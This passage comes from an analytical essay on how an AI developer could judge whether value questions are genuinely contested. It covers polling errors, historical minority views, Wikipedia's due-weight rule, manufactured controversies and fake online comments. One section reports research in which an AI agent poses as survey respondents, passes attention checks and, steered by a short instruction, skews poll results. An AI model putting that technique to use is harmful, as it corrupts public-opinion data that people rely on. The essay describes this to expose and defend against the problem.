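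YouGov's chief scientist, Douglas Rivers, largely accepted the criticism. In *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science*, he told the magazine Undark that staff had relaxed their quality checks for people under 30 to get enough respondents in that group, and should have excluded about half of them.

In *A viral poll result got debunked. People are learning the wrong lesson*, the political scientist John Sides (2024) defended opt-in polls against the many people who had concluded they were worthless. He wrote that opt-in polls had been more accurate than random-sample polls in the 2020 presidential election, and that YouGov is one of the better firms. He thinks the sampling method matters more for some groups and topics than for others, and that readers should be wary of any single finding about a small group and a sensitive subject. Rivers adds that random samples are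 less random than they sound, because only about 2% of people contacted for a typical one now take part.

### How a few insincere answers distort a rare view

Simple arithmetic shows why the same kind of poll can do well on an election and badly on Holocaust denial. Let s be the share of respondents who answer insincerely, y the share of those who say yes anyway, and t the share of sincere respondents who say yes. The poll will report

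(1 − s) × t + s × y.

Suppose insincere respondents say yes half the time and the true figure is Pew's 3%. To get a reported 20%, the share of insincere respondents, s, must be (0.20 − 0.03) / (0.50 − 0.03), or about 36%. Sincere respondents then contribute about 2 percentage points and insincere ones 18, so about nine in ten apparent Holocaust deniers would have answered insincerely.

The one-half is an illustrative assumption, and the abortion results show that it can't hold for every question. If 36% of the young respondents were insincere and half of them chose the answers against abortion, the poll would have reported 33% instead of 48%. If Rivers's estimate is right and everyone YouGov should have excluded was insincere, 37% of that group agreed with the Holocaust statement and 73% opposed abortion. Careless respondents don't choose answers at random. In an earlier study of opt-in polls,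 Pew Research Center (2020) found that bogus respondents tend to pick positive answers, whatever the question.

Most polls contain far fewer insincere respondents than this one probably did. The 2020 study put them at 4% to 7% of opt-in samples, and Undark gives 1% for random samples. But even 5% is enough to spoil an estimate of a rare view. If they say yes half the time, the results are these:

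| True share saying yes | Reported share | True contention | Reported contention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 20% | 21.5% | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| 3% | 5.4% | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| 0% | 2.5% | 0 | 0.05 |

The error is s × (y − t), where s is the share of respondents who are insincere, y is how often they say yes, and t is how often sincere respondents do. It disappears when the two groups say yes equally often. This is roughly true in a close election, which is why I think Sides is right and the Holocaust result was still badly wrong. When almost nobody holds a view, there are very few sincere supporters to offset the false ones. Pew's own 3% may be slightly too high for this reason. Pew also says it would not have chosen the wording, since people who are confused or have no opinion tend to agree with any statement they see.

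In extreme cases, an apparent minority disappears entirely once researchers remove the bad answers. In a 2020 survey for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, 4% of the Americans surveyed said they had drunk or gargled diluted bleach to prevent COVID-19. Litman, Rosen and colleagues (2023), in *Did people really drink bleach to prevent COVID-19?*, repeated the survey with two samples of about 600 and 700 people. They added simple word-matching questions to catch people who weren't paying attention, and questions with only one possible answer, such as "Have you ever suffered a fatal heart attack?" In the second sample, anyone who reported a dangerous practice had to confirm that they had meant to give that answer and had done what they reported on purpose. Every report of swallowing cleaning products came from a respondent who failed one of the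 checks.

More often, the checks leave a smaller group of real believers. Kerr, Marques and Williams, in *Conspiracy theories*, describe a survey of 810 New Zealanders that included an invented theory that the Canadian army was breeding giant raccoons to invade nearby countries. In the survey, 7.2% of respondents supported this theory, and 8.3% admitted at the end that they had answered insincerely at some point. The two groups overlapped and together made up 13.3% of the sample. Excluding them reduced the share who believed that governments were hiding a link between 5G phone networks and the coronavirus from 6.5% to 2.7%. The lower figure is probably more accurate, although some of the excluded respondents may have sincerely believed the 5G theory.

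When a poll is about values, trap questions like these should be about impossible facts, not unpopular opinions. Nobody can sincerely report having had a fatal heart attack, so a yes proves that something is wrong with the respondent's answers, but an unusual moral opinion doesn't prove this. A pollster in 1840 who discarded everyone in favour of freeing all slaves at once, on the grounds that no serious person could think so, would have removed the abolitionists from the data.

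### Views that a cut-off would have dismissed

Once a developer has removed most of the false answers, they could have the AI treat any question as settled if dissent falls below a minimum, such as 5% of the public. This would keep Holocaust deniers and apologists for slavery from making a question look open.

A 5% threshold would also have excluded the abolitionists. In the American presidential election of 1840, James Birney of the antislavery Liberty Party won about 7,000 of 2.4 million votes, or 0.3%. Four years later he won about 2.3%. Votes are an imperfect measure, because some abolitionists refused to vote on principle and others supported candidates with a chance of winning. But it is unlikely that many more than 5% of voters wanted immediate abolition in 1840.

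The early campaign for women's suffrage was smaller still. About 300 people attended the women's rights convention at Seneca Falls, New York, in July 1848. Elizabeth Cady Stanton's proposal to demand the vote was the only resolution that even these sympathisers did not support unanimously. American women did not get a constitutional right to vote until 1920.

Part of the trouble in both cases was that the count left people out. Enslaved people made up about 15% of the American population in 1840, so a poll they could answer safely would have put opposition to slavery far above any likely cut-off. This argument is weaker for women's suffrage. Women were half the population, but many had never been asked to consider voting, and a poll in 1848 might have found most of them indifferent or opposed.

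A defender of cut-offs can answer that these examples are selective, because we remember the small minorities that were later vindicated and forget the far more numerous others. Suppose that 200 moral views each have the support of less than 3% of the public, and that later generations will accept four of them. A developer who escalated all 200 would waste reviewers' time on 196. Abolitionists were a small minority and were correct, but the defender is right that this doesn't make the next small minority likely to be correct.

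But the argument shows only that a view's small size is a poor reason to take it seriously, not that it is a good reason to dismiss it, since the four views and the 196 are all small. Wrongly dismissing a view can also do more harm than wrongly taking one seriously. A reviewer may lose an afternoon on a bad argument, whereas an AI that settled the question of slavery for millions of users in 1840 would have helped keep people enslaved.

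Vindication comes too late to help a reviewer sort fringe views at the time, so the reviewer would have to examine the reasons for them, as the epistemic criterion requires. In 1839 the abolitionist Theodore Weld published *American Slavery As It Is*, which drew much of its evidence from Southern newspapers, including slaveholders' advertisements describing the scars and brands of people who had escaped. A sceptical reader could look these up. Holocaust denial has failed such scrutiny. When the writer David Irving sued a historian for calling him a denier, an English court examined his use of sources at length and ruled in 2000 that he had deliberately misrepresented the evidence.

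Checking facts would not have settled the argument about slavery, since someone could accept everything in Weld's book and still deny that Black people had equal standing. A reviewer could have asked how that denial fitted with the Declaration of Independence, which most slaveholders professed to admire. This would have exposed an inconsistency in many arguments for slavery, though not in those that rejected equality outright. Even so, it would have been enough for the reviewer to see, without deciding who was right, that the abolitionists had a case that needed an answer.

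### When 2% of the country is most of the people affected

Some small minorities matter because a decision affects them much more than it affects others, whether or not their view turns out to be right. Suppose a law makes families wait three days before burying anyone. A religious community that makes up 2% of the country buries its dead within a day. Another 0.5% of people would also choose a quick burial but don't mind waiting. The other 97.5% would have waited anyway and don't object to the law.

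If 90% of the religious community object, the objectors make up 1.8% of the country and national contention is 0.04. An AI that relied on this figure would treat the law as uncontroversial. But the community makes up four-fifths of the people whose funerals the law would change, so 72% of those people object, and contention among them is 0.40.

A national poll would measure this community's opinion badly even if the developer thought to look for it. A sample of 1,000 would contain about 20 members. If just 1% of the other 980 respondents ticked the community's religion by mistake, about ten outsiders would be counted as members, making up a third of the group. Since none of the outsiders object to the law, the community's opposition would seem to be about 60% instead of 90%. NUTMEG would also work poorly on a subgroup this small.

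*The Perils of Cherry Picking Low Frequency Events in Large Sample Surveys* (Ansolabehere, Luks and Schaffner) shows that this kind of error can produce an entirely false finding. Other researchers had used a very large American survey to estimate how many non-citizens vote illegally. In a simplified version of the survey, 19,500 citizens and 500 non-citizens take part, and one citizen in a thousand ticks the wrong citizenship box. About 19 citizens are then counted as non-citizens. If 70% of citizens vote, the data will show about 13 non-citizen voters even though no non-citizen voted. In the real survey, 85 people said in both 2010 and 2012 that they were not citizens, and none of them had cast a valid vote in 2010. Asking about membership twice would also help reduce this error for the religious community.

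British polls have already gone wrong about a religious minority. In 2025 the Bible Society, a Christian charity, published a report based on YouGov's opt-in surveys, which found that the share of young adults in England and Wales who regularly go to church had more than tripled between 2018 and 2024. Pew Research Center's *Has there been a Christian revival among young adults in the U.K.?* cites the British Social Attitudes survey, which uses random samples and found that the share in Great Britain was 8% in 2018 and 6% in 2024. The Bible Society withdrew its report in March 2026, after YouGov admitted that the data were flawed. According to NatCen, the research institute that runs the British Social Attitudes survey, YouGov blamed fraudulent responses. These respondents probably wanted rewards and weren't trying to sway a debate, but a developer who used such a panel to find out what young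 churchgoers think would have heard largely from people who don't go to church.

The better method is to recruit a separate sample from the community, for example through random addresses in the areas where its members live. This is slower than asking its leaders, but leaders may not speak for the members. Young people or women in the community might welcome the law and be afraid to say so in front of the others.

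People heavily affected by a decision have a claim to be heard, which is weaker than a claim to get their way. Slaveholders, for example, stood to lose a great deal from abolition, but that did not entitle them to block it. It can also be hard to say who is affected. A compulsory vaccination programme would directly compel parents who refuse vaccines, but it would also protect their children and other people's. Deciding who counts as affected is therefore partly a value question, and a developer who defines the affected population narrowly enough can make almost any group a majority of it.

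### Ranking views by their sources

Under Wikipedia's rule of due weight, an article should cover each view in proportion to its prominence in reliable published sources, not to the number of editors or members of the public who hold it. Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, offered a rough guide in 2003. If most people in a field hold a view, an editor should easily find it in standard reference works. If a significant minority hold it, the editor should easily be able to name prominent supporters. If almost nobody holds it, it belongs at most in an article of its own, even if it is true and the editor can prove it.

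The due weight rule resembles OpenAI's instruction to weigh views by their acceptance and evidential support, but it counts acceptance only among sources with a reputation for checking evidence. It handles Holocaust denial very well. Historians who have studied the records agree that the Holocaust happened, so an editor doesn't need to know whether 3% or 20% of the public denies it. For the same reason, a general article about the Earth doesn't discuss the theory that it is flat.

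People can test a source's reliability on factual questions without first agreeing on the answers. They can see whether a newspaper corrects its mistakes and whether other researchers can repeat a laboratory's results. They have no comparable test for value questions, and a medical journal's record on vaccine safety doesn't make it an authority on whether vaccination should be compulsory.

Wikipedia's editors run into this difficulty when they decide which sources to trust. In 2024 about 120 of them spent two months discussing the Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism. They concluded that it was generally unreliable on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, but roughly reliable on antisemitism where Israel and Zionism were not involved. More than 40 Jewish organisations objected. The dispute was partly about factual accuracy and partly about when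 criticism of Israel counts as antisemitism, which depends on one's values. So the editors had to take a position on something close to the contested question before they could decide whose opinion on it to count.

A similar dispute arose in November 2025 over an article called "Gaza genocide", which described Israel's conduct as genocide without attributing the judgment to anyone. According to Semafor's *Wikipedia founder says 'Gaza genocide' page lacked neutrality* (2025), Wales wrote on the article's discussion page that this broke the neutrality rule because the claim was "highly contested". Wilmot (2026), in *A Wikipedia Of Alternative Facts?*, recounts that Wales wanted the article to say that governments, campaign groups and legal bodies had variously made and rejected the accusation. Other editors, who had spent a great deal of time weighing the evidence, were angry, and one told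 him to "show your homework". Both sides accept that reliable sources should decide, but the rule doesn't settle whether to count a government's rejection of the accusation, as Wales's approach does, or to give it little weight, as an editor who cares mainly about expertise might.

Due weight also makes the weight given to people's values depend on the accuracy of the outlets that publish them. Wikipedia's editors downgraded Fox News as a source on politics and science, partly because it had played down the COVID pandemic. That is a fair reason not to cite it on infection rates. But if the outlets where conservatives mostly make their moral arguments get facts wrong, those arguments lose weight too, even though a false statistic about a virus has no bearing on whether abortion is wrong.

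Due weight gives even less space to the views of people who can't publish. An editor following the rule in 1840 would have consulted newspapers, universities, churches and courts. Several Southern states had made it a crime to teach enslaved people to read, and Frederick Douglass, who escaped from slavery in 1838, did not publish his autobiography until 1845. The rule would have given enslaved people's judgment of slavery almost no space, and under Wales's guide, their being right would not have changed that.

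For the kidney question, however, searching published sources has an advantage over every signal that depends on public argument. Specialists in medical ethics have long argued about whether patients' past behaviour should affect their treatment, so a developer who searched their work would find serious arguments on both sides, even though the question has no hashtag or edit war.

This suggests applying the rule differently to the two parts of a mixed question. On whether vaccines are safe, a developer can follow due weight as it stands and let the balance of reliable sources decide. On whether vaccination should be compulsory, the proportion of sources on each side means little, but the sources are still useful for finding arguments. One careful published case against compulsion that opponents have responded to in detail is a reason to keep the question open, even if a hundred articles take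 the other side. Some groups publish little, such as transplant patients with a criminal record, so the developer would still have to ask them directly.

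## Manufactured controversy

Published arguments can show that a question is open, but people with enough money can pay for arguments that make a settled question look open. Ceccarelli (2011), in *Manufactured scientific controversy*, describes speakers who try to promote or delay a policy by announcing that scientists are still debating something on which they overwhelmingly agree. Her three cases are the denial that HIV causes AIDS, scepticism about global warming, and intelligent design, which its supporters present as a scientific rival to evolution. The speakers appealed to widely shared norms, such as hearing both sides, and defenders of mainstream science mostly answered them badly.

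The same tactic would work on an AI that escalates contested questions. Someone could fake a dispute to keep the AI from giving a straight answer, or hide one to get it to settle a question it should have left to people.

### Disputes without an expert consensus

Ceccarelli can compare the announced debate with what scientists think. Value questions have no such baseline, because no body of specialists can establish that compulsory vaccination is right or wrong. Exposing a manufactured dispute about values therefore requires examining how the disagreement arose, rather than showing that one side is mistaken. This means checking whether the people taking part exist and mean what they say, and whether a hidden sponsor is behind them.

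Funding and coordination alone are weak evidence that a controversy is manufactured. In the 1830s the rich New York merchants Arthur and Lewis Tappan paid for much of the American campaign against slavery. The American Anti-Slavery Society posted its papers to the South, and volunteers collected hundreds of thousands of signatures for petitions to Congress, often on printed forms with identical wording. Southern politicians blamed the quarrel on outside agitators, and a developer who treated money, organisation and identical wording as signs of manufacture would reach the same conclusion. But the people who signed were real, they opposed slavery, and they knew whose petition it was. Deception is a better sign of manufacture, whether it involves invented participants, a concealed sponsor or claims that the people spreading them know are false.

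On a mixed question, the deception may affect only the factual part. Wawrzuta, Jaworski and colleagues (2021), in *Characteristics of Antivaccine Messages on Social Media*, note that early studies of antivaccine websites found both fears about safety and the complaint that compulsory vaccination violates people's right to decide for themselves. In Britain, many of the fears go back to Andrew Wakefield, a doctor at a London hospital. Weinel (2008), in *Counterfeit Scientific Controversies in Science Policy Contexts*, recounts that Wakefield told a press conference in 1998 that the combined vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella might cause autism. In his published study, which covered 12 children, he and his co-authors stated that they had not proved a link. Later research refuted the claim.

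The objection to compulsion does not depend on that claim. A parent may accept that serious reactions are very rare and still believe that the state has no right to impose even a tiny risk on her child to protect other people's children, and no medical trial could prove her wrong.

A pollster could partly separate the two objections by asking opponents of compulsion whether they would still object if the vaccine were as safe as doctors say. Suppose 30% of the public oppose compulsion and two-thirds of them would drop their objection. That leaves 10% opposed, and contention falls from 0.42 to 0.18. People aren't very good at predicting what they would think, so a deliberative poll would be a better test.

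Correcting the facts may resolve less of a dispute than one expects. De Melo-Martín (2023), in *On the Harms of Agnotological Practices and How to Address Them*, attributes much of the opposition that people blame on misinformation to disagreement about values. She cites figures from Germany, where 77% of people considered climate change a global emergency but only 44% fully agreed that each person is responsible and should behave in a climate-friendly way.

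### Four marks of a counterfeit debate

Weinel wanted to help policymakers recognise fake scientific controversies before they have to decide. He imagines waking up one morning convinced that kiwi fruit causes lung cancer, and telling the newspapers. Even if the story spread and worried citizens formed pressure groups, no government should treat this as a scientific controversy. From the example he derives four requirements for a real one:

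1. The claim fits in with existing science as far as it can.
2. The person who started the dispute has relevant expertise, which can come from long practice as well as from formal training.
3. Somebody has done research that supports the claim.
4. The relevant experts are still arguing about it.

A controversy that fails any one of these criteria is counterfeit. Weinel thinks Wakefield had enough expertise, but Wakefield's research did not support what he told the press.

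Weinel's main case is South Africa. A trial published in 1994 found that the drug AZT roughly halved the risk that a pregnant woman with HIV would pass it to her baby. The South African government planned to try the drug in every province, then shelved the plan in 1998 because of the cost. In October 1999 President Thabo Mbeki gave parliament a different reason, that the drug might be dangerously toxic, and urged members to read about it on the internet. Mbeki had no training in the subject and had barely spoken to specialists. Weinel finds evidence that Mbeki had visited websites run by a small group who denied that HIV causes AIDS. The dispute therefore fails the expertise criterion. It lasted until the courts forced the government to provide the drug, and Weinel roughly estimates that a national programme would have prevented 105,000 infections in babies over three years.

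The government had defended the same policy in two ways, and Weinel's requirements apply to only one of them. He says that he could not use them against a president who preferred to spend the money elsewhere, or who did not want to depend on foreign drug companies. Those are political choices, and by presenting the matter as a scientific controversy, Mbeki prevented a political debate about them. An AI that exposed the false technical reason would have made clear that the question for people to decide was how South Africa should spend its health budget, and it would have left that question open.

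Tobacco is a harder case for Weinel, who mentions it only in passing. An industry executive had written that "doubt is our product", and tobacco companies paid qualified scientists to do real research. Much of the resulting dispute would meet the first three requirements, so the verdict depends on whether experts were still arguing. Some were in the late 1950s, when the eminent statistician Ronald Fisher, who advised the industry, denied that the evidence showed that smoking causes lung cancer. By 1964, when the US Surgeon General's committee concluded that smoking did cause lung cancer in men, the dispute would have failed the test. But a sponsor can make a dispute look active for decades longer by continuing to pay experts to argue.

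Outsiders can also find it hard to tell whether experts are still arguing. In the early 1990s the physicist Joseph Weber lobbied Congress against a gravitational-wave observatory that would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. He said his own much cheaper detectors were just as sensitive, and he had published papers to support this. Almost everyone else in the field had rejected the claim in the 1980s, but only in conversation at conferences, without writing it down. A reader of the journals would have found a dispute that specialists knew was over. A language model that judges controversies from published text is in much the same position.

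### Who bears the cost of a mistake

Biddle and Leuschner (2015), in *Climate skepticism and the manufacture of doubt*, start from inductive risk, which is the risk of harm from accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one. They hold that dissent damages knowledge when all of these conditions are met:

- Wrongly rejecting the accepted view would probably have severe consequences.
- The dissenting research breaks established scientific standards.
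- It shields producers from risk at the public's expense.
- The producers and the people at risk are mostly different people.

Tobacco meets all four criteria. If the companies' critics were right, smokers and the people around them would die while the companies profited. The research that cast doubt on the danger was often poor.

In their book *The Fight Against Doubt* (2018), Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann object that the account misses other clear cases. People who deny that HIV causes AIDS work against the interests of the drug companies that sell the treatments, as do people who spread fears about vaccines. Even climate change denial, Biddle and Leuschner's own main example, helps oil producers but hurts renewable energy producers. These cases make the account much less useful, because a developer who relied on it would not have flagged South Africa's AIDS policy. They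 don't refute it, since its conditions are only meant to be sufficient.

De Melo-Martín and Intemann go further and argue that no available criterion is reliable. A useful one would have to pick out the right research before the harm is done. Bad faith is hard to detect in time because people hide bad motives, and the public learned what the tobacco companies had intended only many years later. Motives also don't determine whether a claim is true. De Melo-Martín gives the example of the sugar industry, which funded research in the 1960s and 1970s into the role of fat in heart disease. The findings were arguably sound, even though they drew attention away from sugar. Taking a scientific argument to the public isn't suspicious in itself either, since groups whom scientists don't recognise as experts may have no other way to be heard.

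She also points out that companies can manufacture agreement. In the 1990s, drug makers helped create a medical consensus that understated how addictive prescription opioids are. An AI that looked only for invented dissent would have accepted that consensus and passed it on to patients.

The criterion's unreliability matters more for some uses than for others. De Melo-Martín allows that even a poor criterion can be good enough for choosing which research to examine more closely, but not which to ignore or ban. The same distinction seems right for escalation. Signs that a dispute was manufactured are a good reason for a developer to investigate it, but a much weaker reason to let an AI settle it.

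Miller, in *When is Scientific Dissent Epistemically Inappropriate?*, replied in 2021 with three new conditions. Dissent is inappropriate, he argues, if any of these is true:

- It arose or entered policy through a politically illegitimate process, for example through massive lobbying.
- Acting on it would distribute the risks of error unjustly.
- It sets a standard of evidence outside the workable range, or one chosen to rule out an unwelcome result.

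For the last condition, he gives the example of an industry researcher who fed genetically modified corn to ladybirds. Nearly all of them were dead after eight days. In a later experiment the researcher stopped recording after seven days and declared the corn safe.

Tobacco clearly fails on the distribution of risk. AIDS policy is more complicated because the two sides disagree about what the risks are. Doctors say that withholding treatment endangers patients, while the deniers say that the treatment causes the illness, so each side can accuse the other of injustice. In such cases Miller would rely on whichever view is more likely to be based on knowledge. A consensus is probably based on knowledge if the experts mean the same things by their terms, if evidence from many different methods points the same way, and if people with different interests and politics share it. He thinks the medical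 consensus on HIV meets these conditions, and he attributes the dissent to the personal investment of a few scientists and the political support they gained.

Miller's reply gets both cases right, but on AIDS it relies mostly on an appeal to consensus, and value questions have no equivalent. His condition about injustice also becomes circular when the dispute is about values. A person who thinks compulsory vaccination is unjust and a person who thinks refusing it is unjust could each use the condition to dismiss the other. Miller accepts that ethicists and political institutions have to decide which distributions of risk are just. An AI that dismissed a dispute because one side's position was unjust would therefore be deciding the question it was supposed to escalate. His condition about process works better, because people who disagree about vaccination can still agree that nobody should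 invent supporters.

Philosophers continue to propose criteria for telling genuine scientific controversies from bogus ones. Martini and Andreoletti (2021), in *Genuine versus bogus scientific controversies*, offer six and apply them to the argument over statins, drugs that lower cholesterol.

### Value judgments inside scientific dissent

Elliott, in *Navigating Dissent by Managing Value Judgments*, thinks criteria like Miller's are effective in flagrant cases but not in difficult ones. He proposes finding the value judgments in the dispute and making them explicit. For him, a value judgment is any choice that requires weighing considerations instead of following a fixed rule. This includes choices about evidence, such as how much weight to give a patient's story relative to a clinical trial.

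His example is Lyme disease, a bacterial infection spread by ticks. Medical guidelines recommend antibiotics for 10 to 28 days. Some patients remain ill, and a minority of doctors treat them with antibiotics for much longer. Prominent experts have called this approach unscientific and unethical, because researchers generally read the trials as showing no benefit and long courses can have serious side effects. The dissenters reply that some trials did find improvements in fatigue, that many participants had already taken a lot of antibiotics, and that the trials tested only one drug at a time.

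Elliott suggests telling patients plainly that most experts advise against the treatment and that others disagree, without saying who is right. Somebody with mild symptoms would be foolish to take the risk, but a person whose life the illness has ruined might reasonably judge it differently. A chatbot could follow this advice without first deciding whether the controversy is genuine. It could report the trial results as settled within their limits, and leave the patient and her doctor to decide how much risk is worth taking.

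In the South African case, the method would have brought out the arguments about cost and foreign dependence. It would have helped much less with tobacco, and Elliott concedes that it is not designed for cases that consist mainly of corruption or error. He adds that value judgments play some part in nearly every dispute. That may be true, but a company can exploit it by calling a fact it dislikes a matter of judgment.

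### Fake commenters and trolls

All of these criteria assume that the people in a dispute exist. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American communications regulator, invited comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites. It received more than 22 million. Arbel (2021), in *New York Attorney General*, reported the results of the state's investigation: a campaign funded by the broadband industry had submitted millions of fake comments supporting repeal. The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality* and Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021) give the other figures:

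| Source of the comments | Position | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign funded by broadband companies | For repeal | 8.5 million |
| One college student in California | Against repeal | 7.7 million |
| Unknown | Against repeal | 1.6 million |
| Everyone else | Mixed | About 4 million |

About four in five comments were fake, and the fakes were split almost evenly for and against repeal. If the other 4 million comments had opposed repeal by 90 to 10, their contention would have been 0.18, and adding the fakes would have raised it to 0.48. If those 4 million had split 50 to 50, contention across all the comments would have been 0.50. We can therefore learn almost nothing from the overall figure about how much real people disagreed.

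A planning document for the industry's campaign said the comments would give the FCC "cover", according to Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign*. The contractors that the broadband companies paid to find supporters had used real people's names and details without consent, and three of these firms agreed to pay $4.4 million. The investigators found no evidence that the broadband companies knew about the fraud. The companies wanted the look of public support and the contractors wanted their fees, so it isn't clear whose intentions an investigator should examine, which is the difficulty with motives that de Melo-Martín describes.

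Obscure questions are much easier to manipulate with fake comments. A consultation on whether a criminal record should count in allocating a kidney might draw 200 genuine comments. If all 200 were opposed, adding 40 fake comments in favor would raise contention from zero to 0.28.

Someone can create the impression of a dispute without taking a side. David Broniatowski and colleagues studied nearly 1.8 million tweets about vaccines from 2014 to 2017 and found that Russian trolls, people running accounts under false identities, had posted for and against vaccination in similar numbers. McNeil (2018) reported in *Russian Trolls Used Vaccine Debate to Sow Discord, Study Finds* that the same accounts had interfered in the 2016 American election. Automated accounts that existed to spread malware or advertising mostly took the antivaccine side. According to the study's abstract, which RealKM (2018)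 reprinted, accounts posing as ordinary users create a "false equivalency" and so erode public agreement about vaccines.

Fake accounts can raise a question's contention score by posting on both sides. For example, if 950 of 1,000 real users support vaccination, contention is about 0.10. Adding 200 fake users, half on each side, raises it to 0.22. If all 200 supported vaccination, it would fall to 0.08. Whoever controls the fake users could also inflate edit-war and retweet-network scores by having the accounts revert or endorse one another.

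Broniatowski's team measured what the accounts posted, which doesn't show that readers changed their minds. De Melo-Martín warns that studies of misinformation can rarely establish what it causes people to do. Finding trolls in a dispute also doesn't show that the dispute is fake. *Identifying and Analyzing Health-Related Themes in Disinformation* found Russian trolls posting for both the American left and right on many health topics, including abortion, which Americans were arguing about long before Twitter existed. A developer who finds fake accounts should exclude them and count again instead of declaring the question settled.

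### Survey answers written by AI

Polls are harder to fake than comments because the pollster decides who takes part, but many online polls rely on panels that anyone can join. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that fills in surveys while posing as a person with a given age, income, education and other traits. Most of the tests used o4-mini, an OpenAI model that newer models have since surpassed.

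The agent faced 20 standard attention checks 300 times each and made 10 mistakes in 6,000 attempts, a pass rate of 99.8%. It also never claimed an impossible experience, such as having been to the moon. These checks catch careless respondents, but they evidently don't detect software that reads every question.

Adding a short instruction biased the answers. Without it, 38% of the agent's personas preferred the Republican candidate for president in 2028. That share rose to 97% when the agent was told to favour the Republicans and fell to 1% when it was told to favour the Democrats. The personas still reported about the same mix of party loyalties, so the sample would have looked normal to a pollster who checked only that. Westwood then looked at seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 election, which averaged about 1,600 respondents, and found that between 10 and 52 fake respondents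 would have been enough to change which candidate was ahead.

Those polls were nearly tied, so a few votes mattered a great deal. When an escalation rule relies on a poll, a forger needs far fewer fake responses to manufacture a controversy than to manufacture a consensus. Suppose 3% of 1,600 genuine respondents dissent, and the developer lets the AI settle anything with less than 5% dissent. Thirty-four fake dissenters would push dissent above 5%. If 20% of the genuine respondents dissented instead, the forger would have to add more than 4,800 fake supporters of the majority to make the question look settled. The lower the threshold, the fewer fake dissenters the forger needs to manufacture a controversy.

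Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that Westwood showed only that an agent can complete a survey when given the link. To distort a real poll, the agent would have to join a panel, build a credible history and evade the checks that panel companies run on devices and on patterns across many surveys. They also complain that Westwood has not released the agent's code, so nobody can repeat the test. One of them works for the panel company Prolific and another used to advise it, which gives them an interest in the answer, but the objection is sound. Westwood had conceded part of it, noting that a forger would need accounts that the panels select, and that polls that recruit by random address are probably immune.

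Rothschild and colleagues argue that nobody has demonstrated serious contamination, and they don't measure it themselves. The measurements so far are fairly reassuring about autonomous agents. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) reports a study that found very little sign of them on nearly all the platforms researchers use. The exception was Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where chatbots appeared to have completed 16% of the surveys. That was in April 2026, and both the agents and the incentive to use them may have grown since.

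Real people who let a chatbot write their answers are a more common problem. Westwood cites a 2024 sample in which 34% of respondents admitted using AI on open-ended questions. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) reports obvious signs of it in up to 45% of submissions to the researchers' own lab. One supposed participant wrote, "I don't experience confusion in the same way humans do". These people may have ticked the yes-or-no boxes honestly, so a poll's percentages could still be accurate, but their written reasons would be unreliable. A developer needs those reasons to tell whether someone objects to compulsion or believes a false claim about autism.

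### When people come to believe it

A dispute that began with deception can continue among sincere people. Kbaier, Kane and colleagues (2024), in *Prevalence of Health Misinformation on Social Media*, note that antivaccine campaigners still use Wakefield's claims, long after scientists discredited them. Most parents who repeat the claims today are presumably just frightened for their children. The South African dispute may have been sincere from the start. Weinel declines to guess why Mbeki questioned AZT, and would call the controversy counterfeit even if Mbeki was sincere.

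The origin of a factual belief matters even when people hold it sincerely. If a million parents believe that a vaccine causes autism because of one discredited study, their number adds nothing to the evidence in that study. An AI can answer the question from the evidence, however many people believe the claim. It should still explain the answer to believers with some care, since de Melo-Martín and Intemann think such claims take hold mainly where people have lost trust in scientific institutions.

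A value should still count when someone has deliberately promoted it. In 1993 the tobacco company Philip Morris helped to set up the National Smokers Alliance, which recruited smokers to oppose smoking bans as an attack on their freedom. The company wanted to sell cigarettes, and many members had probably never thought of themselves as a political group before the campaign. But whether the state may stop adults from smoking in a bar is a real question about liberty, and a smoker who resents the ban deserves a hearing whatever first made her think about it. Most people get their values from parents, churches or parties that wanted them to have those values, so a rule that excluded deliberately promoted values would exclude most values.

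Counting everyone who sincerely holds a view rewards manufactured controversy to some extent. A company whose campaign misleads enough people for long enough will eventually have sincere supporters, and an AI that counts them will escalate the question. Ignoring those supporters would penalize them for having been deceived, which seems worse. A developer can reduce the reward by sending reviewers only the value question and telling them who funded the campaign.

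Researchers could also test how much the campaign's origin still matters by telling half of a sample who paid for it and comparing their answers with the other half's. If smokers object to the ban just as much when they know about Philip Morris, the objection has become their own. A drop in objections would be harder to interpret, because people sometimes abandon a good argument when they dislike the person who paid to spread it. A Virginian who learned in 1836 that two New York merchants had funded the antislavery papers might well have thought less of the papers, although he had learned nothing new about slavery.

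## Turning the signals into a decision

Whether the evidence is a split in a poll, a total from an edit history or a percentage from a simulation, a developer still has to choose how strong it must be before the AI hands a question to people. That choice depends on how much harm the AI would do by settling a contested question, and how much by handing over an uncontested one.

### The escalation threshold

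An AI can escalate a question that isn't contested, which wastes a review, or settle one that is, which is a miss. Let p be the probability that a question is contested, R the cost of a needless review and M the cost of a miss. Escalating has an expected cost of (1 − p) × R, because the review is a waste only if the question isn't contested. Settling has an expected cost of p × M. Escalating is therefore cheaper when

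p > R / (R + M).

In 1980 Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer gave doctors a rule of the same form for deciding whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. If a miss is five times as bad as a needless review, the cut-off is a probability of 1 / (1 + 5), or one in six.

In this rule, p is the probability that a question is contested, which is different from both the share of people who dissent and the contention score. A developer has to learn from past questions how scores translate into probabilities. If reviewers had examined 200 past questions with contention scores around 0.3 and judged 80 of them contested, p for the next question with a similar score would be about 40%.

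Now suppose that 10% of the questions an AI receives are contested. A detector flags 90% of those and wrongly flags 20% of the rest. Out of 1,000 questions, the results are these:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contested | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Not contested | 180 | 720 | 900 |
| Total | 270 | 730 | 1,000 |

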